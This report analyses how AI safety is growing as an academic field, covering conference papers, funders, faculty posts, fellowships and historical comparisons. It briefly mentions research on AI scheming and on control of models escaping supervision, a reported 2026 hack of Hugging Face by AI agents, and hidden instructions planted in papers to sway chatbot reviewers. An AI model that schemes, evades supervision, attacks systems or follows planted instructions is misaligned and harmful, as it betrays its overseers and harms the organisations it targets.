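The clearest sign of change after 2022 is the growth in AI safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. An AI model classified all 55,794 papers they accepted between 2019 and mid-2026 from their titles and abstracts. It labelled nine papers from 2019 as AI safety (0.3% of those accepted that year), 48 from 2022 (1.0%) and 999 from 2026 (8.3%). The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

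Most of the recent papers came from researchers with no visible connection to the older safety community. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 with available text. The search used a fixed list of organisations and could miss an acknowledgement in an appendix, but it would have had to miss hundreds of linked papers for this conclusion to be wrong.

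These numbers depend heavily on what counts as safety. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was the largest subject over the whole period, with 657 papers. Another 298 were about making models robust against deliberate manipulation, which many researchers would study even without an interest in catastrophic risks. Only nine were about control, limiting the damage a model could do if it were trying to escape supervision. So the conferences have accepted the parts of AI safety closest to normal machine learning much more readily than the rest.

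*The state of global AI safety research*, by ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific publications, also finds that safety research is growing fast but is still a tiny part of AI research. American universities and companies lead the field, and Chinese organisations are less prominent in safety research than in other areas of AI.

Some universities have put existing professors in charge of safety centres. Stanford University's *Our People* lists three faculty directors for its Center for AI Safety, one from computer science and two from aeronautics, where engineers have long had to show that a system is safe. The University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute* announced five-year leadership terms at an institute that studies technology and society. One appointee, the computer engineer David Lie, wanted the institute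 to become Canada's main centre for AI safety research.

Nobody seems to have published a proper count of AI safety professors. The nearest substitute is *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, a partial list from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours of roughly 60 academics who might supervise a doctorate in the subject.

### What the funders pay for

The field's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all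 of 2025.

Several smaller funders also support university research. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, runs fellowships named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of former Google head Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, funds this work too. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project with money from other governments, foundations and companies. In 2023, NSF started a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with Open Philanthropy as a partner.

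| Scheme | What it pays for | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 technical call | Projects, computing, new university laboratories, non-profit institutes | About $40 million; grants of $50,000 to $5 million |
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | University research projects | About $11 million in the first round |
| Buterin fellowships | Doctoral students and postdocs | |
| Schmidt Sciences' 2025 programme | Research projects | $10 million for 27 projects |
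| Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call | Projects of one to three years, with access to computing | Up to $1 million, or $1–5 million |
| Alignment Project | Research projects | £27 million in total; 60 grants in the first round |

None of these schemes pays for a faculty position. The closest is the "academic start-up package" in Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, which helps a new professor set up a laboratory. People could apply while still looking for a faculty position, even if they were also considering industry. The package resembles the award Spafford proposed in 1997 for security graduates who became professors, which also left the department to provide the position.

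Most of the money pays for projects too short to cover a doctorate. Open Philanthropy expected a typical project to last between six months and two years, and Schmidt Sciences' 2026 grants run for three years at most. The Buterin fellowships support students directly, and applicants have to find a faculty mentor. Professors who join the Future of Life Institute's community can also ask the institute to fund their graduate students or postdocs.

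Grants from Schmidt Sciences' 2025 programme averaged about $370,000, and several went to people in ordinary computer science departments. Adams (2025), in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*, describes two projects at the University of Illinois. Ohio State's *Event Recap* reports that three of the university's professors shared a $500,000 award and that a fourth, Sachin Kumar, received $92,364 for work on the safety of language models while they are running. At Spafford's 2009 estimate of $250,000 per PhD, which is below today's cost, the larger award would pay for two students and Kumar's for just over a third of one.

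Computing is the other large expense. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* says Schmidt Sciences also offers computing resources, help from software engineers, and credits for using companies' models. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy offered to cover similar costs and promised quicker decisions on some of these requests. This support could matter more to a professor than a slightly larger grant, since a department can't easily hire two engineers for eighteen months.

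Schmidt Sciences set a 17 May deadline for its 2026 call on trustworthy AI and planned to announce decisions that summer. It also ran a smaller call on interpretability, with grants of $300,000 to $1 million for research on detecting and steering deceptive behaviour in language models. Its AI2050 fellowships are larger but much broader. Schmidt Sciences (2025) offered more than $18 million to 28 scholars, some working on safer models and others building AI scientists or applying AI to biology and medicine.

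The Alignment Project started in July 2025 with over £15 million and added £12 million when it announced its first 60 grants. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business were among the original backers, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. The companies' money now reaches professors through a government institute, which is an improvement on the direct grants that caused much argument in fairness research, but the companies still have an interest in which problems get attention. According to an announcement by Schmidt Sciences, the project's advisory board includes the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter.

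### Where most of the money goes

Coefficient Giving's 2026 announcement names four recent grants, and none of them is to a university department:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving
- more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control
- $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress
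- $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety

Even if a computing PhD now costs $500,000, the Resolution grant alone could have paid for 320 students' entire PhDs. Coefficient Giving spent the money differently because it thinks AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, and it wants organisations that can start work immediately. It approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after the first conversation, faster than most universities could advertise a post.

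Coefficient Giving chose which four grants to publicise, so they don't show what share of its money goes to universities. It still looks for academic applicants, though. In March 2026, UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) told the university's science faculty about a Coefficient Giving scheme to help people enter the field. The message came from the office that handles foundation money, so the university's scientists could hear about AI safety funding the same way they hear about any other grant.

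### Few posts carry the name

The University of York's *Lecturer in AI Safety* (2026) advertised a permanent post in summer 2026, paying £46,049 to £56,535. A lectureship is the usual first permanent academic job in Britain. But the post was in a group that has worked on the safety of complex engineered systems for nearly four decades, with companies such as Rolls-Royce and Jaguar Land Rover among its partners. Candidates needed to know about safety analysis as well as AI, so someone whose doctorate tested whether language models deceive their developers might not have qualified.

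The University of York had also advertised a lectureship in AI safety the summer before. Either the group was growing or it had failed to fill the first post.

Tenure-track posts are more commonly in AI generally. An undated page of vacancies from AcademicJobs lists such posts at the University of Arizona and Carroll University, while the AI safety post it lists, at Carnegie Mellon, is a postdoc. Safety researchers can apply for general posts like these, as fairness researchers did, but the posts are not reserved for safety.

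Donors have endowed chairs in AI, but no university seems to have one specifically in AI safety. The University of Toronto's *U of T establishes new Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence* describes a $20 million chair, half paid for by Google and half by the university. It is named after Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known people warning about the dangers of AI, but its holder can work on any part of the subject. *Harvey Mudd Establishes New Endowed Professorship* (2026) announced a chair in AI with an emphasis on "human-centered" work at Harvey Mudd College, an undergraduate college. A funder that can commit $352 million in a month could easily pay for several chairs in AI safety.

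### Conferences and forums

A safety researcher who needs papers for tenure can send them to ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, which every computer science department recognises. Some newer conferences are more specialised. SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, began in 2023 under the IEEE, which also runs the oldest security symposium. It suits people who study how to attack and defend models. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025.

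The association's name covers both safety and ethics, but researchers in the two fields seldom work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, published in the association's proceedings, describes them as working largely separately. Safety researchers concentrate on deceptive AI and threats to human survival, and ethics researchers on present harms such as bias. A professor of algorithmic fairness could be a useful tenure referee for a safety researcher, but only if they read each other's work.

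Many alignment researchers publish first on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rational thinking, or on the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site that grew out of it. Readers respond within hours, often in detail. But joining the Alignment Forum requires earning the trust of existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong, and a job in AI alignment isn't enough. An established machine learning professor might find this a strange way to join a scientific discussion.

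Krueger tried to explain to LessWrong's readers in 2023 why this put academics off. He wrote that the forum had endorsed ideas with little evidence behind them, and that some established researchers concluded its members were confident because they knew so little. He also reported three reasons researchers outside universities gave for not submitting to conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write a machine learning paper, and they were too busy and didn't want to. Doctoral supervisors normally teach their students how to write papers.

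Researchers who do want a university career are at a disadvantage if they rely on the forums, because tenure committees can give little weight to a forum post, however influential. Posting a preprint (a paper made public before peer review) avoids this problem, since researchers can later submit the same paper to a conference. Researchers throughout machine learning already do this.

### Training without a doctorate

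The best-known training programme is MATS, which matches people early in their careers with experienced researchers who supervise a project. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, it started as a part-time project run by Stanford students. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that MATS admits 4–7% of applicants, takes cohorts of around 100 more than once a year, and has seen over 80% of its alumni go on to work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving helps fund MATS, so it isn't a neutral source, and people who get through such competitive selection might well have found jobs in the field anyway.

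80,000 Hours cites an estimate that programmes like this would train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026. North American departments reported a similar number of doctorates across all of computing, 2,198, to the Computing Research Association for 2025. But a fellowship typically lasts a few months and produces one project, while a doctorate takes five years or more. By the end of a doctorate, the student has usually had to choose problems, recover from failures and help younger students.

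Fellowships replace doctorates for people who only want a research job. Someone can finish a fellowship at 23 and join a non-profit or a company straight away. Doing a doctorate instead can mean giving up a lot of pay. The average stipend for a computer science doctoral student is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. Universities rarely give a professorship to someone without a PhD, so every talented fellow who skips the doctorate is one fewer candidate for a faculty post.

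Fellowships can also lead to a doctorate. A fellow who has written a paper with a well-known mentor has a stronger application and a clearer idea of whether a research career would suit them. Coefficient Giving's account of MATS does not include how many of its alumni go on to graduate school. Without that figure, it is hard to say whether the programme has increased or reduced the number of future professors.

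Student demand has changed what some existing professors work on. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that it had pushed academics who study language processing towards mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal parts produce its answers. They wrote that students needed advisers and funders needed people to give grants to. Fellowships probably add to this pressure by sending universities applicants who already know what they want to study.

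AI safety is short of the experienced people a doctorate is supposed to produce. 80,000 Hours says the field has many people early in their careers and few seasoned managers. It also says the number of people working full-time on reducing AI risks grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, and that nearly 1,000 people who took courses from BlueDot Impact now have full-time AI safety jobs. Both counts can be right only if BlueDot taught most of the field, the field has grown a lot since 2025, or the counts define a safety job differently.

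### Professors who leave, and a few who arrive

Several of the first professors to work on AI safety have gone to companies. Anca Dragan of Berkeley went to Google DeepMind to lead its safety and alignment work, and Sam Bowman of New York University joined Anthropic. Others have started non-profits. Jacob Steinhardt, also of Berkeley, co-founded Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems, and Bengio, who remains a professor in Montreal, founded LawZero to develop safer AI.

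Universities often let a professor take leave to work at an AI company, so faculty counts may not reflect the departure. But the department can't fill the post, and the absent professor is unlikely to take on many new students. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto went to Anthropic and then came back with direct experience of how a company tries to make its models safe.

Krueger told Transformer that many researchers think they have to work in industry to study the best models. Jacob Hilton, who studied reinforcement learning at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalls having plenty of freedom there, but thinks it would be harder to get now. Another former employee described policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for anything that might look bad. Someone whose best work stays inside a company will also find it hard to get a university job later, because hiring committees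 judge candidates by their publications.

Fewer people seem to move the other way. Hilton left OpenAI for a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. Saphra is joining the faculty of Boston University, but from a research institute at Harvard, not a company. Coefficient Giving would like more people to move as Hilton did, and has launched Project Tailwind for people who want to start ambitious safety organisations. It thinks staff at the leading AI companies are especially promising founders.

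The evidence for AI as a whole is a reason to be cautious about blaming companies for the shortage of safety professors. CSET's *AI Faculty Shortages*, from a Georgetown research centre, finds little evidence that professors' moves to industry had distorted the academic job market, and suggests that policymakers may have misunderstood why universities lack people to teach AI. But it concerns teaching and predates the recent rise in AI companies' pay. Losing five senior professors also matters far more in a field that has only a few dozen than in computing generally.

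### The dispute over insularity

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, that the field is a community held together by shared moral beliefs as well as research. Its members meet through online forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions, many of which have roots in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Someone can therefore learn what to work on, get trained, win a grant and find readers without having to persuade an outsider.

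Transformer gives examples of how closely connected people in the field are. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and has hired people from the organisations that fund and recruit for the field. Its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. Many people in the field also live near one another in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and some share houses or date each other. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the article is also an example of the field funding criticism of itself.

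The training programmes add another connection. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises a placement in which fellows help investigate grants, write parts of future calls for proposals and talk to possible applicants. A funder of MATS can therefore train its own future staff there. This is a sensible way to find good grantmakers quickly, but it also makes the next grantmaker less likely to be a sceptical academic from another field, such as statistics.

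The practical worry is that a few people's tastes determine what everyone works on. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the 21 research areas in its 2025 call leaned towards subjects its evaluators already knew. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability misguided and blamed it on Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Researchers in language processing have complained that newcomers to the subject ignore the academic literature and rediscover methods already in it. A conference reviewer from outside the community could easily have caught this duplication.

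A 2025 paper made a more serious accusation about research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It compared this research to attempts to teach apes language about fifty years ago, when scientists who badly wanted the animals to talk read too much into their signs. It also said that most of the papers claiming to find scheming came from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. The critics took the danger seriously and wanted stricter experiments.

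Critics outside the field also object to who gets to define safety. *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate as the British government was putting £100 million into an AI task force.

People in the field disagree with one another more than these criticisms might suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many thought the main threat was a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals, but more of them rejected such standard views than the interviewer had expected. But 17 people can't represent a whole field, and people who argue constantly about strategy can still share blind spots about evidence. The conference figures are a better reply to the criticisms, since by 2026 most safety papers at the three main conferences came from people with no detectable link to the community.

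People who work outside universities mostly defend the choice by saying it is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he thinks is like three years in other fields. Peer review in machine learning has also become less reliable, as overworked reviewers hand the job to chatbots. ICML has extended its ethics rules to condemn this and to forbid authors from hiding instructions in their papers that tell a chatbot to give a favourable review.

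This is a good argument for releasing results early, but not for skipping peer review. Researchers can still submit a paper after everyone has read it, and they lose only the time it takes to write it properly.

Access is a stronger reason to do some kinds of work outside universities. In 2025 a leading model took more than 100,000 specialised chips to train, and no university can pay for that. Before a model is released, only the company's staff and outsiders it admits can study it. After OpenAI's agents carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, Redwood's chief scientist helped conduct an independent investigation, according to Coefficient Giving. A professor with lectures to give and a grant tied to a different project would have struggled to join it at short notice.

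But a lot of safety research doesn't require training a new model or seeing an unreleased one. Professors can examine models whose inner workings are public, or pay to use a company's model, and several funders will now cover that cost. Transformer also reports that some company employees have little more access than academics, but that people still believe they have to be in industry.

How much this should worry the field depends largely on when powerful AI arrives. Hilton points out that someone who expects it within two years may see no point in writing papers. That person would have even less reason to start a doctorate that ends in 2031. Coefficient Giving leans towards short timelines but says most of its work would be worth doing under long ones too. If timelines turn out to be long, the students who skipped graduate school in 2026 will be in their thirties, with plenty of experience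 but no PhD, when universities are looking for people to teach AI safety.

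## Which causes of growth in the earlier fields also hold for AI safety?

Computer security and algorithmic fairness grew under different conditions, and AI safety shares some of them with each field. The table covers eight conditions that could have helped or hindered growth. A cause has to come before its effect, so the middle columns describe each field before its main growth. For security, that means before the rise in PhDs between about 2001 and 2009, and for fairness, before the first FAT* conference in 2018.

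| Condition | Security, before growth | Fairness, before growth | AI safety now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public shock | Yes, in 1988 | Yes, in 2016 | Yes, in 2026 |
| Patient funding | Rare | Rare | Large sums, mostly in short grants |
| Affordable problems | Mainly in cryptography and theory | Yes | In some topics |
| Access to data or systems | Poor | Good | Good for public models, poor for the newest |
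| Credit in established venues | Yes, after a long wait | Yes | In topics close to machine learning |
| Demand for teaching | Yes | Some | Many students, few required courses |
| Competitive academic pay | No | No | No |
| Political standing | Strong | No major opposition | Mixed |

Two fields are too few to show which of eight conditions mattered most. For example, fairness had better data and quicker access to good conferences than security did, and either could explain why it grew faster. The comparison is more useful for showing which conditions a field can grow without. Both fields grew even though companies paid more than universities, so lower academic pay can slow a field without stopping it.

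### Growth that came from computing as a whole

Computer science as a whole was hiring more for most of this period, so a field could gain professors just by keeping its share. Wills found 223 institutions advertising posts for 2015 and 423 for 2024, an increase of 90%. The real increase may have been smaller, because the edition for 2020 reports 394 institutions and a 48% rise over five years. That implies about 266 institutions in 2015, and an increase of 59% by 2024.

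The count also varies widely from year to year. Wills found 400 institutions advertising for 2022, 70% more than in the pandemic year before, which implies about 235 for 2021. A Computing Research Association (CRA) summary for 2023 gives 437 institutions and close to 1,000 posts. Departments had mostly gone back to hiring, so a rise in security posts between 2021 and 2023 would not by itself show a sudden interest in security.

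A field's share of posts is therefore better evidence than its count. Security had 19% of posts for 2023 and 18% for 2024, which Wills calls typical of the previous five years. Changes in the number of security posts over those years mostly followed computing as a whole. But because shares add up to 100%, a boom in AI hiring lowers security's share even if departments want as many security professors as before.

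Computing doctorates overall rose by about 60% between the mid-1990s and 2006–07, which is too little to explain the earlier jump in security PhDs. Universities produced about seven security PhDs in 2001, or perhaps 13 if Spafford's list missed half of them, and at least 50 in 2009. That is nearly four times even the higher estimate for 2001.

The number of AI safety papers has also grown much faster than the number of papers overall. The percentages for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS imply that the conferences accepted about 3,000 papers in 2019 and 12,000 in the incomplete count for 2026. Over the same period, the number of safety papers rose 111-fold and their share of accepted papers about 28-fold. Both multiples are rough because there were only nine safety papers in 2019, but the conferences' fourfold growth explains only a small part of the increase.

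Fairness researchers looked for their first posts while departments were expanding, but AI safety researchers are looking at a worse time. In March 2025, the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Hiring Pulse Survey* (2025) collected responses from 134 department leaders. 90% had started a faculty search that academic year, and those with openings had an average of 3.2 tenured or tenure-track posts to fill. But the association reports that student numbers then fell, with new bachelor's enrolments in computer science down 12.9% in 2025 and total master's enrolment down about 26%. When enrolment falls, departments lose fee income and their usual argument for another post.

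Interest in AI only partly makes up for this. AI's share of advertised posts rose from 21% in Wills's edition for 2024 to 29% for 2026, according to Academic Jobs, which names no source for its figures. But the total number of posts fell so much that the number of AI posts dropped from about 185 to 171. A safety researcher applying for general AI posts is more likely to match what departments want, but has slightly fewer posts to apply for.

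### Shocks and money

The Morris worm drew outside attention to computer security, and ProPublica's report on COMPAS did the same for algorithmic fairness. Fairness had a conference within two years of the report, but a large rise in security PhDs came more than a decade after the worm. Researchers in both fields had begun to meet before these events. Such events probably help most when researchers already have results to show and newcomers can start work immediately.

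The nearest equivalents for AI safety are the incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into real systems, above all the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. That attack can't have caused the growth in conference papers, because ICLR and ICML had already chosen their papers for the year. The first posts that could show any effect are those advertised for 2027. A student who applied for a doctorate because of the attack would start in 2027 and finish in about 2032.

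University researchers also have less access to evidence than they had in 1988. Anyone whose computer the worm infected had a copy, so Spafford could analyze it and publish a report. OpenAI controls the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and outsiders can study the attack only as far as the two companies allow.

Neither earlier field had much long-term funding before it grew. Fairness grew anyway because its research was cheap. The best-supported explanation for security's slow start is unreliable grants. AI safety has more money than either field had at a similar stage, but most of its university grants last three years or less. Transformer reports that US federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, so the field depends heavily on donors who worry about AI risk. A university would take a risk by creating permanent posts on the assumption that one donor would keep paying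 for students.

### Problems a university can afford

Cryptography and fairness spread through departments because established theorists could work on them with familiar tools and little equipment. AI safety used to be closer to this. Less than ten years ago, a handful of AI chips was enough to train a language model, but no university can now afford to train a leading one. Adam Gleave, founder of the non-profit FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science "is not structured to support that".

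Professors have mostly chosen topics that don't require highly capable models. For example, the main machine learning conferences have accepted far more papers on interpretability than on control. Researchers can study the inside of a small public model with modest equipment, whereas control research is most useful on models capable enough to cause harm. Control is also a newer subject, so cost is probably only part of the reason.

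Being able to publish at conferences that tenure committees take seriously is the condition most likely to have mattered in both earlier fields. Both had such conferences before their numbers of professors rose. Security researchers spent years building their own, while fairness researchers could use NeurIPS from the start, which is consistent with fairness gaining faculty faster. AI safety researchers can use NeurIPS too, provided reviewers recognise their topic as machine learning.

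This advantage matters less to people who don't want a university career. Gleave said that by the time a big paper appears at a conference, people have usually seen it on Twitter.

### Students, pay and politics

Teaching gave universities a reason to keep creating security posts even when research money was short. It did less to support fairness posts, because universities often added ethics sessions to existing courses. AI safety has plenty of would-be researchers. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and Naomi Saphra said that academia "is not hurting for students". But while a crowded undergraduate course gives a university a reason to create a post, people who want a supervisor are more likely to persuade an existing professor to change topics.

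The pay gap is probably more serious for AI safety than it was for security, because it can draw people away before they start a doctorate as well as after they finish one.

Political support is hard to rely on. Computer security had strong support in Washington but still received much less money than Congress had authorised. Fairness met no major opposition there in its early years, but by 2025 agencies were cancelling grants because of words such as "diversity". AI safety has funding from the British government, but US research agencies are rather cautious about it. Political conditions for fairness changed in less time than two doctorates take, so a department can't assume that today's conditions will last until a new assistant professor comes up for tenure.

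### A theory of new fields

The sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, try to explain why new fields succeed by treating them as similar to social movements. On their account, a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people object to the direction of their own field. It is more likely to succeed if its members can get jobs, money and other resources, have places to meet potential recruits, and present their ideas in a way that appeals to people already in the field.

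The claim about high-status people fits fairness well, since Cynthia Dwork and Jon Kleinberg were already prominent. It fits security less well, because much of the early work began with a military customer that wanted better computers. AI safety is somewhere in between, since Eliezer Yudkowsky had no academic standing but Stuart Russell had a great deal.

*R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on the article, says a movement's two basic resources are money and opportunities to publish, and that its members eventually need secure academic posts. AI safety will test the claim about posts, because it has plenty of money and a growing number of papers but few posts of its own. The notes also record the claim that a tight job market helps movements by encouraging dissent, which doesn't fit algorithmic fairness because that field grew while departments were hiring eagerly.

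AI safety has more places to meet recruits than either earlier field had, including fellowships, forums and shared houses. But most of them are outside universities and may lead people away from a doctorate. The first fairness workshops took place at machine learning conferences, where many potential recruits were already doctoral students.

How researchers present their work may affect whether they can apply for a post at all. In *Assistant Professor, Artificial Intelligence*, an advertisement for several posts starting in autumn 2026, the University of Arizona asked for expertise in AI-driven cybersecurity or in "trustworthiness, explainability, or fairness in AI". Someone who studies the inner workings of language models could reasonably apply under explainability, but a researcher who works on preventing a takeover by AI systems would find it harder to show that their work fits.

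These histories fit Frickel and Gross's theory fairly well, but so would almost any successful field, since it is hard to think of one that succeeded without jobs, money or recruits. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), an essay on the sociology of ideas, argues that Frickel and Gross offer a list of helpful conditions rather than a general theory, and that they say little about how particular institutions or sources of money changed particular fields.

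Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, records Frickel's view that case studies alone can't reveal much about the wider forces that produce new fields. Frickel wanted more comparisons between disciplines and countries. He also wondered whether new fields come in waves, as protests do, citing social psychology and criminology in the 1930s and women's studies and African American studies in the 1970s. If they do, fairness and AI safety may both have grown after 2016 partly because machine learning was booming, and their other similarities may have mattered less.

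### What happened when foundations built fields

Luke Muehlhauser, who interviewed Frickel, later studied for Open Philanthropy how philanthropists had helped young fields to grow. He chose cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk as it looked in 2016. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) concludes that obvious methods such as workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and centres often work. "Often" may be too optimistic, because he found many of his cases in collections about the history of philanthropy, including one on its successes. He studied only one field, bioethics, thoroughly.

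Foundations and other early funders spent perhaps $10–20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools required a course in medical ethics or bioethics, and bioethicists had already written a suitable textbook. New medical technology and research scandals had made the subject urgent, but the early centres had prepared people to respond. AI safety is in a similar position after the 2026 break-ins, and it has many more papers and researchers than computer security had when the Morris worm appeared.

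Bioethicists also had an opportunity that AI safety professors may not have. The American Medical Association had largely stopped making authoritative statements on ethics, so courts, officials and legislators turned to philosophers, theologians and others. In Europe, medical organisations kept their authority, and bioethicists had less influence. AI companies employ many of the best-known safety researchers and have the most capable models, so governments may go to them rather than to a university. AI safety professors would then have less influence, as bioethicists did in Europe.

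Law and economics, the use of economic analysis to study legal rules, is a better match for fairness. A newcomer needed no laboratory and could quickly write a paper that changed how lawyers discussed a subject. One fellowship programme paid economics students to take law degrees, and 16 of its 33 fellows (48%) got academic posts. A computing field breaks even at about 9%. The programme presumably picked promising people, so the comparison makes it look more effective than it was. Programmes at Chicago, Yale and Harvard also put pressure on rival universities, and eight more universities got programmes between 1986 and 1989.

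Geriatrics, the medical care of old people, shows what long-term funding can achieve. By 2012, the John A. Hartford Foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million. It paid for doctoral students, researchers and new centres, and worked with its grantees to get questions on geriatrics into medical licensing exams. The exam questions gave medical schools a reason to teach the subject even without the foundation's money. No comparable exam requires programmers to know about AI safety.

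Muehlhauser also looked at two fields that barely grew: cryonics, which preserves people at low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, and molecular nanotechnology, which aims to build things atom by atom. Advocates of both sought popular attention before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields, who then tried to keep them out. Muehlhauser is very unsure how much this limited growth, because the ideas may not be feasible. AI safety's early years on internet forums were similar. But most of its recent conference papers come from people with no visible link to the original community, so researchers from neighbouring fields seem to have joined it.

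### Customers, victims and closed models

One objection to comparing AI safety with computer security is that security had paying customers. The Pentagon wanted secure computers, and companies later wanted staff who could stop break-ins. AI companies have some reason to pay for safety research, since customers don't want a model that ignores instructions, but much less reason to pay for research that might delay a product. Muehlhauser raises a similar problem with free-market economics. Its supporters included the businesses and wealthy people likely to benefit from it, so its methods might not work for a movement without such supporters.

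However, customers helped academic security less than this objection implies. Companies also hired away most of the field's PhDs. Employer demand helped universities mainly by making students want security courses, so AI safety's lack of required courses may be a bigger handicap than its lack of customers.

Algorithmic fairness dealt with harms that were already happening, and students could study them with free data. The 2026 incidents partly answer the objection that AI safety deals only with imagined harm, because the agents attacked a real organisation, Hugging Face. But an attack on a company's computers is also a security problem, so a dean who wants to respond could approve a post in security, where the department already has courses to teach and colleagues who can judge the applicants. The break-ins will probably influence professors' research before they affect which posts departments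 advertise.

AI safety also has no good substitute for the COMPAS records. Researchers can run many experiments on public models, but they usually have to invent the situation in which the model might misbehave. That makes it easier to dispute whether the results matter outside the laboratory, as has happened with research on scheming.

Historical examples help least with the problem that companies control the newest models. COMPAS was proprietary, but outsiders could compare its scores with arrest records without knowing how it calculated them. Security researchers without access to classified systems could still work on ordinary Unix machines. AI safety researchers can similarly query a public model or study the internals of an open one. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, in which case results from smaller ones could be falsely reassuring.

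Leaving this work to the companies can make bad news harder to publish. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be face "a much, much lower bar" for publication than claims about its downsides. Universities would normally give researchers more freedom to publish bad news, but a professor who needs a company's permission to study its unreleased models has to consider whether publishing it will jeopardize the next request.

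## How many AI safety professors could this path yield, and how soon?

Suppose AI safety has 60 professors now. If the field gained professors only by training PhDs, it would have about 57 in ten years. If five established professors also moved into it each year, it would have about 105, and if donors paid for five new posts a year as well, about 145. These estimates come from the pipeline formula, using rates for computing as a whole because nobody seems to have measured the rates for AI safety.

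### How many PhDs become professors?

The formula depends on s, the share of PhDs who become professors, which is easy to overestimate. According to the Computing Research Association, about 33% of new computing PhDs from US universities went into academia in 2025, counting only graduates whose jobs were known. If all of them had become professors in their own field, a field with 60 professors would grow to about 170 in ten years.

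Academia also includes postdocs and teaching jobs, though, and the Computing Research Association's figures on PhDs' jobs don't separate these from professorships. Its hiring figures give a good idea of the difference. It reports that departments filled 303 assistant professorships in 2025. Among the new professors whose previous position it knew, 17% came straight from a PhD and 38% from a recent postdoc. If the same shares apply to all 303, about 51 came straight from a PhD and about 115 from a recent postdoc.

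Departments awarded 2,198 doctorates that year. The 51 people who went straight into assistant professorships equal 2.3% of that number, and adding the former postdocs raises the share to 7.6%.

The true share could be higher or lower than 7.6%. That figure includes some new professors who earned their PhDs abroad, which makes it too high. But it leaves out PhDs who became professors at colleges without doctoral programmes or in other countries, which makes it too low. Comparing former postdocs with the 2025 graduates also lowers it, because the postdocs graduated earlier, when universities awarded fewer doctorates. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 10–20% of PhDs across all subjects get permanent academic jobs, so 15% is a reasonable upper value to test.

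### Ten years in three scenarios

The starting figure of 60 is roughly the number of people on the 80,000 Hours list of possible doctoral supervisors. Each professor graduates 0.45 PhDs a year, the median for computing in 2025, and 4% of professors leave the field each year.

In the first year, the 60 professors graduate 60 × 0.45 = 27 PhDs, of whom 7.6%, or 2.1, become professors in the field. In the same year, 60 × 0.04 = 2.4 professors leave. The net loss is about a third of a professor, or 0.58% of the faculty, and the field shrinks by the same percentage every year after that. After ten years it has 60 × 0.9942¹⁰, or about 57, professors.

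A professor who stays for 25 years trains about 11 PhDs. On average, 0.86 of them become professors in the field, which is slightly too few to replace the professor who trained them.

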